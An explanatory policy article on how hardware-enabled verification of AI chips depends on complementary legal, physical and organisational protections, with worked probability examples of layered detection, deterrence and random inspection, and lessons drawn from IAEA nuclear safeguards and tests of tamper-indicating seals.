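# How verification built into AI hardware relies on protections outside it

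## What hardware verification covers and what it leaves to other protections

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are functions in or attached to AI hardware that report on or limit how or where it is used. Researchers and governments are interested in them because training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that somebody has to buy, ship and house. With reliable evidence from the chips, a regulator or a rival state could check whether a developer follows a rule without reading the developer's code.

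Suppose a company tells an inspector that its data centre runs only approved software, and every chip in the building produces a true statement, with a valid digital signature, of the software it has loaded. The inspector still cannot tell from these statements whether an engineer has opened a server and altered the machine, or whether the company has an unreported second cluster in another city. To rule those out, she needs complementary mechanisms, such as a guarded room, a site visit, purchase records or information from an employee. Complementary mechanisms are legal, organisational, physical or separate technical measures that a HEM relies on but does not itself provide.

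### The basic vocabulary

Consumer products already contain hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives examples that include the iPhone, where an HEM blocks unauthorised apps, and video games that use a small security device to stop cheating. For AI, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes network cards and switches, as well as AI chips, in the hardware that can contain HEMs. It adds that some mechanisms need only new firmware or drivers for features that chips already have.

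*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, either a private company or a state that is responsible for the companies on its territory. The verifier checks that compliance and could be a government body or a third party.

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The chip holds a private key, ideally one it generated itself and nobody can read out, and the matching public key is stored in a registry. A protected part of the chip measures the software, signs the measurement with the private key and sends it to a verifier, who uses the public key to confirm that the statement came from that chip. This works only if the private key stays secret, since anyone who copies it can sign false statements on another machine.

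Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, meaning its firmware and operating system. The chip's vendor normally approves this software, though Baker and colleagues think a verifier could do this instead. System software constrains what the chip does after it starts, so a verifier could use secure boot to ensure the chip always keeps the logs an inspection needs.

Confidential computing runs code in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that shields the code from the machine's operator and can attest to what is running. Two parties who distrust each other can use it to run a program on data that each keeps secret from the other. For example, a developer can supply an encrypted model and a verifier can supply encrypted test questions. Both read the test program in advance, the hardware gives only that program access to the data, and the output is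 a signed result that can be as short as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has run pilot safety evaluations along these lines with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has altered it. Tamper-proof hardware should prevent alteration, or stop working when someone attempts it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-proof chips as tamper-evident ones with enforcement built in. O'Gara and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat. Which attackers are relevant depends on the threat model, a statement of which attackers and attacks a mechanism should withstand and which are out of scope. Ordinary chip security mostly protects users from outsiders, whereas verification has to guard against tampering by the user,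 who keeps the machine in its own building.

### Four families of mechanism

O'Gara and colleagues sort HEMs into four families. Workload reports, one of the four, are signed certificates of how much computation a chip performed, whether the job was AI training, or, most ambitiously, whether a particular dataset went into a model. AI chips already count operations for debugging, but users can reset those counters, so workload reports need meters that users cannot alter.

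A report from one chip doesn't show how many other chips worked on the same job. Cluster configuration mechanisms address this. Chips could authenticate the chips they are wired to and, if a regulator wanted a limit, exchange data with no more than a set number of them. This approach assumes that frontier training needs very fast connections between chips, as it has so far, but that assumption is weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a feasibility study of 20 mechanisms, cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

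In a location check, a server at a known place sends a challenge, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Offline licensing goes further than reporting by requiring the chip to have a cryptographic licence that runs out after a fixed amount of work. Without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops. O'Gara and colleagues expect training spread over many sites to be less of a problem for these two kinds of mechanism than for the others.

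### Four kinds of gap

CNAS notes that the makers of commercial hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and the tools for such attacks are getting cheaper, including focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip. The usual protections are guarded buildings, cameras, sealed enclosures and inspectors who check the seals. These do not help if someone inserted a backdoor earlier, at the design firm, the factory or the packaging plant, because the chip is already compromised when it arrives. To address this, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls for multilateral audits of the hardware and software, along with tighter supply-chain security to prevent anyone from manipulating chips before they reach a secure enclosure.

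Other chips lack the mechanism altogether, so a prover who uses them doesn't need to break it. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to spread widely enough. Until then, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says, older chips would run for years "with limited or no guarantees". The protections for this period mostly involve tracking where chips are. Export law can restrict who buys them. A registry can follow each chip from factory to scrapyard, and the small number of plants that make advanced chips, fewer than two dozen as of 2023, makes this easier. A registry would also make location checks more useful, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But a registry built on printed serial numbers is easy to cheat, so it needs a secure identity inside each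 chip, which older chips may not have.

Governments can also search for hidden data centres by their electricity use or heat. Ansari considers this good enough for coarse detection today, but power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. He found no published study of how often the method raises false alarms.

False or incomplete declarations can undermine verification even when every chip has a working mechanism. In the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, the prover declares its large clusters and what it ran on them. The verifier must then establish that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. Signed reports help a good deal with checking declared work but hardly at all with finding undeclared clusters. Even accurate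 reports can mislead. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training run of the language model BLOOM, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations, each small enough to fall under a reporting threshold. Detecting such a split requires organisational measures, such as identity checks on cloud customers and information-sharing between cloud companies.

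Inspections and insiders can also test declarations, but an inspection confirms a declaration only for the day it takes place. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An employee would have seen the chips leave. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to reward people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

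The last gap is misuse by whoever controls the mechanism. A HEM that reports on chips can expose trade secrets, and one that limits them gives somebody control over another party's computers. The standard cautionary example is the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency developed with a built-in way for officials to access private communications. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption. Legal protections could include narrow limits on who sees what, court review and public reporting. Technical protections could include published designs and chips that accept a rule change only when several governments have signed it. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype, so for now preventing misuse depends on law and procedure. These offer little protection between rival states, because the state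 that controls the mechanism may also write the law.

### Filling a gap and adding a backup

A complementary mechanism can be a gap-filling protection or a redundant one. If a chip's secure boot is tamper-evident but not tamper-proof, an owner can break it but will leave marks. Random inspections to look for those marks are a gap-filling protection, because the attack succeeds if the inspectors stop coming or miss the marks. If the chip can instead detect tampering and shut itself down, a server enclosure that can do the same is a redundant protection, because an attacker has to defeat both.

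The same outside measure can back up a hardware check or catch what it misses, depending on the attack. If a smuggler moves a chip to another country, the location check should reveal the move, and a site visit serves as a backup. If the smuggler also extracts the chip's private key and uses it in another device that responds from the old address, the location check passes and only a site visit can reveal that the chip is missing.

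Policy can also treat protections that fill each other's gaps as alternatives, which leaves a company that picks only one with that option's gaps. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates signal-based location checks, supplemented by physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most robust and feasible approach. But if policymakers pursue location checks, the study advises regulators to begin by letting each responsible company use the method it prefers, so that industry can test the options before any one becomes mandatory. The US Chip Security Act, which senators were considering for the annual defence bill in November 2026, likewise lists inspections, company statements and location signals as options, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite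 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Redundant protections also need to be independent, so that they don't share a common failure, meaning a single event, weakness or insider that defeats several of them at once. If one bribed guard can open the enclosure and switch off the camera, the camera adds little to the chance of detection.

### How strong the hardware has to be

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and separates three kinds of attacker.

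| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Changing firmware where secure boot is weak; disguising workloads; exploiting flaws in licence checks | Make cheating dearer than complying, in principle with existing techniques such as signed firmware |
| Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions | Inferring keys from power use or electromagnetic emissions; disrupting a licence check with voltage glitches | Make cheating dearer than complying, with defences against selective physical attack |
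| States with specialised chip laboratories | Editing circuits, probing or reverse-engineering chips; planting a backdoor across a production run | Leave evidence that a verifier can later find |

Ansari argues that a treaty can rely on chips on which an attack by a state leaves traces, even if the hardware cannot keep the attacker out. He reasons that a state laboratory can probably defeat any single chip, but that editing or probing thousands of them one at a time is economically implausible. Inspectors could find the traces on site, by cutting open sample chips, or through inconsistencies in a registry. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep their nuclear commitments but has no power to switch off their facilities.

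The practical case for this standard is strong because state-proof tamper resistance does not exist yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that FIPS 140-3, the US standard for the security of cryptographic hardware, was not written with states explicitly in mind. Leading firms estimate that developing state-proof tamper resistance will take 18 months to four years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found even less agreement about hardware verification between states, with its experts' estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

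The claim that laboratory attacks do not scale is less secure, because some attacks need only a small number of chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that, under a cap on cluster size, a few compromised chips could pass combined training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Ansari himself regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states. A chip with a backdoor from the factory may show no signs of later tampering, so detecting the backdoor depends on audits of the design and the factory.

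Tamper evidence also deters only parties that want to avoid being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use an older classification that separates covert adversaries, who will spend heavily on an attack but want to stay hidden, from open ones, who do not care whether they are discovered. A state that has already decided to leave an agreement can break every seal openly, and the evidence then gives the other parties at most a warning.

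## How to calculate whether added layers improve detection

Most security advice recommends several layers of protection, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "nobody says what a layer is worth". Elementary probability gives at least a rough estimate, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an agreement forbids a company from training AI models above a certain size. The company could break the rule in its declared data centre (route A) or in a hidden one (route B). On route A, the chips' signed workload reports have a 0.6 chance of exposing the forbidden training, and a power meter has a 0.5 chance. On route B, the only detector is a search of satellite images, which has a 0.3 chance.

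### Detectors on the same route

The company gets away with cheating on route A only if both detectors miss it. The reports miss with probability 0.4 and the meter with probability 0.5. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The chance that at least one detects the training is therefore 0.8. For any number of independent detectors with miss probabilities m₁, m₂ and so on, the rule is:

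detection probability = 1 − (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

Each extra detector adds less than the one before. A third detector that catches half of all violations by itself would raise route A's chance of detection only from 0.8 to 0.9.

The multiplication works only if every detector can detect the same attack. If the company has copied the chips' private keys and can forge their reports, the reports will never reveal the attack, and detection on route A depends only on the meter's 0.5. Such an attack is best treated as a separate route. The rest of the example assumes the keys are safe.

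### The weakest route

A company that wants to escape detection will take the route where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues, who divide verification into separate subgoals, conclude that the whole system's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest subgoal. In the example, that is 0.3, however good detection is on route A. The table shows what happens if the verifier can add one more independent detector with a 0.5 chance of catching the company.

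| Where the new detector goes | Route A | Route B | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Route A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Route B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

On route A, the new detector changes nothing overall. On route B, the same detector more than doubles the chance of catching the company.

Baker and colleagues caution that the rule ignores small violations on several routes that add up to a large one. Suppose the company does half of the forbidden work on each of the original routes. If each half is as easy to detect as the full violation, splitting the work backfires because the company has to evade all three detectors, which raises the chance of detection to 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. But smaller violations are usually harder to notice. If halving the work cuts detection to 0.2 on route A and 0.1 on route B, the combined chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, slightly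 lower than if the company had done all the work on route B. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each route at half the overall limit. This helps only if the detectors still work on violations that small.

### Common failure

Route A's 0.8 chance of detection depends on the two detectors being independent. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the company can bribe an engineer who can disable both the workload reports and the power meter. Route A then has no chance of detection in 40% of cases and the original 0.8 chance in the other 60%, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

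*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, gives the same calculation in terms of misses. The chance that two barriers both fail is q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂, where q is the probability of the common failure and m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each barrier misses when the common failure doesn't occur. In this example, the chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

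The verifier could respond in several ways, with quite different results:

- A third detector with a 0.5 chance that the engineer can also disable raises route A from 0.48 to 0.54.
- Better vetting of staff that halves the chance of a successful bribe raises it to 0.64.
- A third detector with a 0.5 chance that the engineer cannot touch raises it to 0.74.

Detectors of different kinds are less likely to fail for the same reason, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes guard one store with two devices that work on different principles. But according to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, diversity does not guarantee independence. Independence is not enough by itself either, since adding a fully independent detector with a 0.05 chance of detection would raise the chance of detection on route A only from 0.48 to 0.51.

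In verification, a company can also choose when to cheat, a problem that accident prevention mostly lacks. Faults in an accelerator occur whether or not the alarms are working, but a company can wait to cheat on route A until it has bribed the engineer. Its chance of detection there is then zero, and the average of 0.48 is far too optimistic.

### Random inspections

Inspectors cannot open every chip, so they check a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips has been altered and the inspectors examine n of them, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is:

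1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, 300 inspections have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the inspector recognises only half of the altered chips she examines, each inspection has a 0.5% chance of finding one, and the overall chance falls to about 78%. Getting back to 95% would take about 600 inspections.

The 78% assumes that the inspector has a separate 50% chance of recognising each altered chip. But the prover probably altered them all in the same way. If there is a 50% chance that inspectors cannot recognise that method, the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%, and no number of extra inspections will raise it above 50%. Here too, the checks would all fail for the same reason, so better training or equipment would help more than a larger sample.

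The formula also gives a low chance of detection when a prover needs to alter only a few chips. If three chips among 100,000 are altered, 300 inspections have less than a 1% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore weak protection against the attack O'Gara and colleagues describe, in which a handful of compromised chips link clusters that should be separate.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies sampling to large training runs. In its scheme, each chip saves a snapshot of the model in its memory at random times. Inspectors then look for a snapshot from a forbidden run, or for signs that someone tampered with the logging. To succeed with probability p in one round of sampling, they need at least this many inspections:

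n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − f × r)

Here f is the fraction of the prover's chips that took part in the run, and r is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. If a chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, r is about 95% over 30 days.

For a prover with 100,000 chips, the paper calculates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, with 90% probability, takes 771 inspections a year. Catching a run the size of the one that trained OpenAI's GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ operations, takes 24,300 because the run could use a much smaller share of the chips. In a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or roughly 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

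These calculations assume that the verifier has a complete list of chips to draw from. Sampling the declared chips does nothing about route B.

### False alarms and escalation

Adding detectors also increases the chance of a false alarm about an honest company, by the same arithmetic. If each of route A's two detectors has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance that an honest company triggers at least one is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With ten such detectors, it would be about 40%.

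Even a 9.75% false-alarm rate is high if few companies cheat. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 companies cheat on route A in a given year. The two detectors catch 40 of them but also flag about 93 of the 950 honest companies, so about 70% of the flagged companies are honest. If the verifier acted only when both detectors raised an alarm, it would falsely accuse two or three companies a year but catch just 15 of the 50 cheats.

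A better option is to treat a single alarm as a reason to investigate. Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps. The verifier first asks for clarification, then runs a focused investigation, for example by sampling more chips at the suspicious site. If that is inconclusive, it can use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows and, in an emergency, demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters. Partial penalties can deter a prover from hiding one serious violation behind many ambiguous ones. The follow-up has to be independent of the original alarm, since a second reading from a faulty meter will probably be wrong too.

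The parties need to agree on these steps before the first alarm. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But cheating becomes safer if the verifier readily accepts malfunction as an excuse. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms, and agreeing on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the design of such a procedure for AI to other experts.

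### When detection deters cheating

Whether a detection probability of 0.65 is high enough depends on what the prover stands to gain and lose. A model from cryptography helps to analyse this. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection. They studied protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private data. Designers had mostly assumed either a weaker adversary that follows the protocol and only snoops, which was often naive, or a stronger one that might do anything, which made protocols slow.

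They measure protection by a deterrence factor, ε. If an attempt to cheat would succeed with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p. Cheating can still succeed, but accepting that risk saves much computation. In one of their protocols, a party sends several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other party opens all but one to check them. The deterrence factor is 0.5 with three copies and each bit of input split into three random shares, and about 0.9 with ten copies and ten shares.

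Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements and gives the condition for deterrence as:

detection probability × penalty > gain from cheating

Asharov and Orlandi derive a more exact version in *Calling out Cheaters* by comparing a cheater's expected payoff with an honest party's. Their version matches the simple one if "penalty" means everything the prover loses by being detected, including any gain it must give back. For a gain worth 100 units, the penalty must exceed 333 when the detection probability is 0.3, but only 154 when it is 0.65.

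Cankaya argues that covert attackers are far cheaper to defend against than open ones because covert attackers have to stay hidden every time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for the opposite case, an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. On route A, where a single attempt escapes both detectors with probability 0.2, an open attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A covert attacker who cheats ten times has about a one in ten million chance of never being detected.

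That last number assumes that the ten attempts are independent, which may be badly wrong. Cankaya acknowledges that a prover can build a private replica of the verification system, rehearse attacks on it and use only those that work reliably. If 0.2 is the chance that the prover has found a method that always works, its chance of escaping detection is still 0.2 after ten uses. Cankaya replies that the attack would have to defeat every layer at once, at every attempt. This is a good reply when the layers are independent, but a poor one if the rehearsals reveal a failure the layers share. Rehearsal helps less against random inspections, because a replica can't show which chips an inspector will pick.

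Plausible deniability also weakens deterrence. If the company can pass off half of its detected violations as malfunctions, a detection probability of 0.65 deters no better than one of 0.325, and the penalty has to exceed 308 instead of 154. Asharov and Orlandi point out that a cheater loses more when the victim can prove the cheating to others, so a lower detection probability is enough to deter cheating. A signed record that any government can check should therefore deter more than secret intelligence that its owner cannot publish.

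The hardest assumption to defend is that a large enough penalty exists. A state that expects a decisive military lead from cheating may gain more than sanctions could take away, and it may already have that lead by the time the evidence arrives. Baker and colleagues note that penalties between states harm both sides, so a prover may doubt that the others will impose them. A prover also acts on its own estimate of the detection probability, so it may cheat if it believes the probability is 0.2, even if the verifier calculates 0.65.

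### Expert ratings, red teams, pilots and the cost of evasion

Researchers have not yet measured most of the probabilities these formulas require for AI verification. They rely on other methods that each supply part of the evidence.

Expert ratings are the most common method. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference, which is the use of a trained model to answer requests, against 12 types of adversary, defined by three levels of capability and four roles. Fifteen of the mechanisms rely on technology that commercial providers already use. Against a state that runs the models itself, 17 are rated inadequate and three partial, mainly because most of the mechanisms depend on a cooperative platform and a state can run models on its own infrastructure.

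Such a table is good for showing where protection is missing, but its entries are Ansari's own judgements. A second rater checked the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. The weighted agreement score was 0.74, or 0.53 unweighted, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The second rater did not check the ratings of how well mechanisms hold up against adversaries, which the finding about states depends on.

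Rating mechanisms one at a time also leaves out how they combine. Ansari rates three mechanisms as partial. Two of them, attestation of the software that runs the model and signed records of an AI agent's actions, get that rating because a state might compromise the provider's keys or attestation systems, so the same compromise may defeat both. The third, a limit on how many requests each customer can make, works differently. The table rates these mechanisms only in words, so there are no probabilities to multiply when calculating their combined effect.

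Other rankings have similar limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 mechanisms by informally assessing their costs and benefits. Baker and colleagues judged each of their mechanisms on its chance of detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government, and on false alarms, confidentiality, security, set-up time and cost. They give reasons for judging their six layers of verification "largely independent", but nobody has tested that judgment on a working system.

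Red teaming, in which experts try to break a system, can correct optimistic ratings. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a system is secure, since a state may have more time, money and specialised equipment than the red team. Red teaming is still the most direct way to look for common failures, provided the team may attack the whole system, including its guards and staff, rather than one device at a time.

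Pilots show whether a system works in a real data centre, what it costs and how often it raises false alarms. They are well suited to measuring false alarms because most participants are honest. For example, about 60 independent trials without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% per trial. Pilots also need planted violations, because they provide almost no evidence about detection unless someone cheats on purpose. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilots, then red teaming, and only then large-scale manufacture.

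A fourth method estimates what evasion would require. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, look for the "enforcement breaking point", the size of violation below which a policy stops working. For hidden data centres, they put it at roughly 10,000 H100 chips or equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts. Facilities above that size need large cooling equipment that is easy to see in satellite images. One classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with nothing on the outside to identify it.

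These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A breaking point shows where a detector stops being useful, which is directly relevant to the buffer that Baker and colleagues propose. However, it does not give the chance of detection above that point.

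The cost of evasion can also change which route is weakest. Suppose cheating is worth 100 units and the penalty is 150. With the bribable engineer, route A has a detection probability of 0.48. If the bribe costs little, the expected payoff is about 100 − 0.48 × 150 = 28. Route B has a detection probability of 0.3, but if the hidden data centre costs an extra 50 units, its expected payoff is 100 − 50 − 0.3 × 150 = 5. The company will prefer route A even though detection is more likely there.

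*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a real proposal. No single detection method rules out a data centre on the seabed, but building one requires pressure vessels from a few manufacturers and ships that lay power cables, both relatively easy to watch. The study concludes that hiding chips underwater is probably much harder than hiding them in other ways. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore focus first on those other ways, though the ranking could change if underwater construction becomes routine.

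## Nuclear safeguards: seals, cameras, inspectors and intelligence

For more than fifty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, work it calls safeguards. In June 2025, it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states (IAEA, 2025). No single measure is enough, so the agency combines material accounting, seals, cameras, inspections and outside information. This is the longest-running example of layered verification, and AI proposals often draw on it.

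Nuclear safeguards, like the verification of AI chips, must protect against a facility's owner rather than outsiders. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) point out in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, a paper from the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, that this owner is a state, which can spend national resources on cheating and has the facility to itself whenever the inspectors are away.

### One container between two inspections

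Suppose a state declares a store of 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium as oxide powder, and an inspector visits once a month. On her first visit, she compares the operator's records with the state's reports, counts the containers, and measures a random sample with instruments that detect radiation through the container wall. This is material accounting, which the IAEA describes in its 2022 safeguards glossary as the measure of fundamental importance. It can expose false records or a container filled with something else, but it only shows the condition of the store on the day of the visit.

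To detect tampering over the next month, the inspector runs a wire or optical fibre through the lid of a container she has measured and joins the ends with a uniquely marked seal. A camera watches the room. Any way the operator might remove material risks detection. Opening the lid means breaking the seal or forging a new one. Cutting through the container wall would leave the seal intact, so inspectors must also examine the container and the wire or fibre. If the operator swaps the whole container for a copy, the copy needs a forged seal, and the camera should have recorded the switch.

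The seal and camera cannot show what is in the container, so the inspector has to measure the contents before sealing it. If the container held a dummy when the inspector sealed it, an intact seal proves only that the dummy is still there.

On her second visit, the inspector checks the seal, reviews the images and compares both with the operator's records. If all three agree, she can usually skip the measurement. If the seal is broken, somebody may have stolen plutonium or bumped the container with a forklift, and she has to measure the contents to find out. The operator could also borrow containers from another site to replace missing ones during the visit. The IAEA counters this by inspecting several sites at about the same time or arriving at short notice.

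Most of these measures are gap-filling protections. The seal covers the weeks between measurements, and the measurements cover what happened before the seal went on. The camera is partly a redundant protection, since it and the seal can both reveal that someone took the container away. None of them would detect plutonium that the state never declared.

### Two devices that must not fail together

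A seal and a camera work well together only if the same trick cannot defeat both. The IAEA made this a formal requirement in its 2001 glossary. Single containment and surveillance requires at least one device to cover each plausible way of diverting material. Dual containment and surveillance requires two devices for each way, chosen so that they are "functionally independent and are not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The agency's examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance. A second seal of the same type would not qualify, because someone who can open the first can probably open the second.

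When inspectors use both a seal and a camera, the result is acceptable only if both devices worked and neither shows tampering. If the lights went out in front of the camera, the inspector has to follow up even if the seal is intact. A cheat therefore has to defeat both devices. The rule also means an extra check for an honest operator with faulty lighting.

The IAEA normally uses dual measures where material is hard to verify, so that inspectors need to remeasure it less often. This approach relies heavily on the devices being independent. The agency ultimately resolves a suspicious seal or a gap in the video by measuring the material again, which is difficult when, for example, an operator has welded spent reactor fuel into a storage canister.

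Independent devices can also depend on the same people. If one corrupt inspector checks the seal and reviews the video, both layers fail. In 2005, Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its inspectors and the staff who interpret their data.

### How much, how soon and how likely

The IAEA sets its detection goals in terms of quantity, time and probability. The quantity is usually one "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal weapon components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else it needs.

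| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

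The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition. The agency may set longer goals for a state that it has concluded has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Even the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal, so a well-prepared state could finish the components before the next inspection.

For probability, the 2022 glossary lists three common levels: 0.9 (high), 0.5 (medium) and 0.2 (low). The agency uses the chosen level to decide how many items to check:

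n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items the state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. In the example, N is 100 and D is four because four containers hold 8 kg. The inspector needs to check 44 containers for the high level, 16 for the medium level and six for the low one.

A state could instead take 80 grams from every container. Any sample would then include containers with missing plutonium, but a quick measurement might not pick up a 4% shortfall. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between methods that find empty containers and more precise ones that find small losses.

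A verification level of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of catching a cheating state because, as with random inspections of chips, the inspector must also recognise a tampered item when she selects one, and the sample covers only what the state has declared. The IAEA expects better detection to deter states more, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

### What happened when experts attacked the seals

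These methods depend on seals that reveal tampering. A team at Los Alamos tested whether they do, counting a seal as defeated if someone could open it and reseal or replace it without detection. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated all 79 non-electronic designs it examined, several of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear purposes. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 seals, including electronic ones, and demonstrated at least one quick, low-tech attack on each. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. By 2005, the team had defeated at least 20 designs then in nuclear use somewhere in the world. The median attack took 43 seconds across the 244 designs the team had studied by 2006.

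These results are strikingly consistent, but they are about two decades old and all come from one group, which chose its own attacks and could practise them. The IAEA's current electronic seals monitor the loop continuously, record each opening and protect the data cryptographically, and the agency requires a vulnerability assessment before it authorises equipment. The Los Alamos results show that nobody should trust a seal without such an assessment, but they do not measure how likely it is that a state could fool a trained IAEA inspector today.

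Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, wrote that simple, inexpensive changes almost always make a seal much better at detecting tampering. Better training for inspectors also helps, because defeating a seal mostly means fooling them.

He also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal. A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to hide the evidence or substitute a fresh seal. An anti-evidence seal starts with secret information and erases it when someone opens the seal. The intruder cannot restore the secret, so an inspector who finds it missing knows the seal was opened. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8.

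### Do weak layers create false confidence?

Johnston (2010) argued in *Layered Security* that backing up a weak seal with a camera and a second seal can make matters worse. At least two dozen times, including at nuclear facilities, he had seen a security manager watch an easy attack, hear about a cheap fix, and turn it down because there were other layers. Often those layers do not protect against the same attack. A fence that keeps outsiders away, for instance, does not make up for a weak seal, because seals mainly detect tampering by insiders, who are allowed through the gate.

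Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made a related argument about guards at nuclear sites. Adding guards raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers, and each guard may make less effort because others are on duty. In one of his models, every additional guard reduces each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and a force of six provides no protection.

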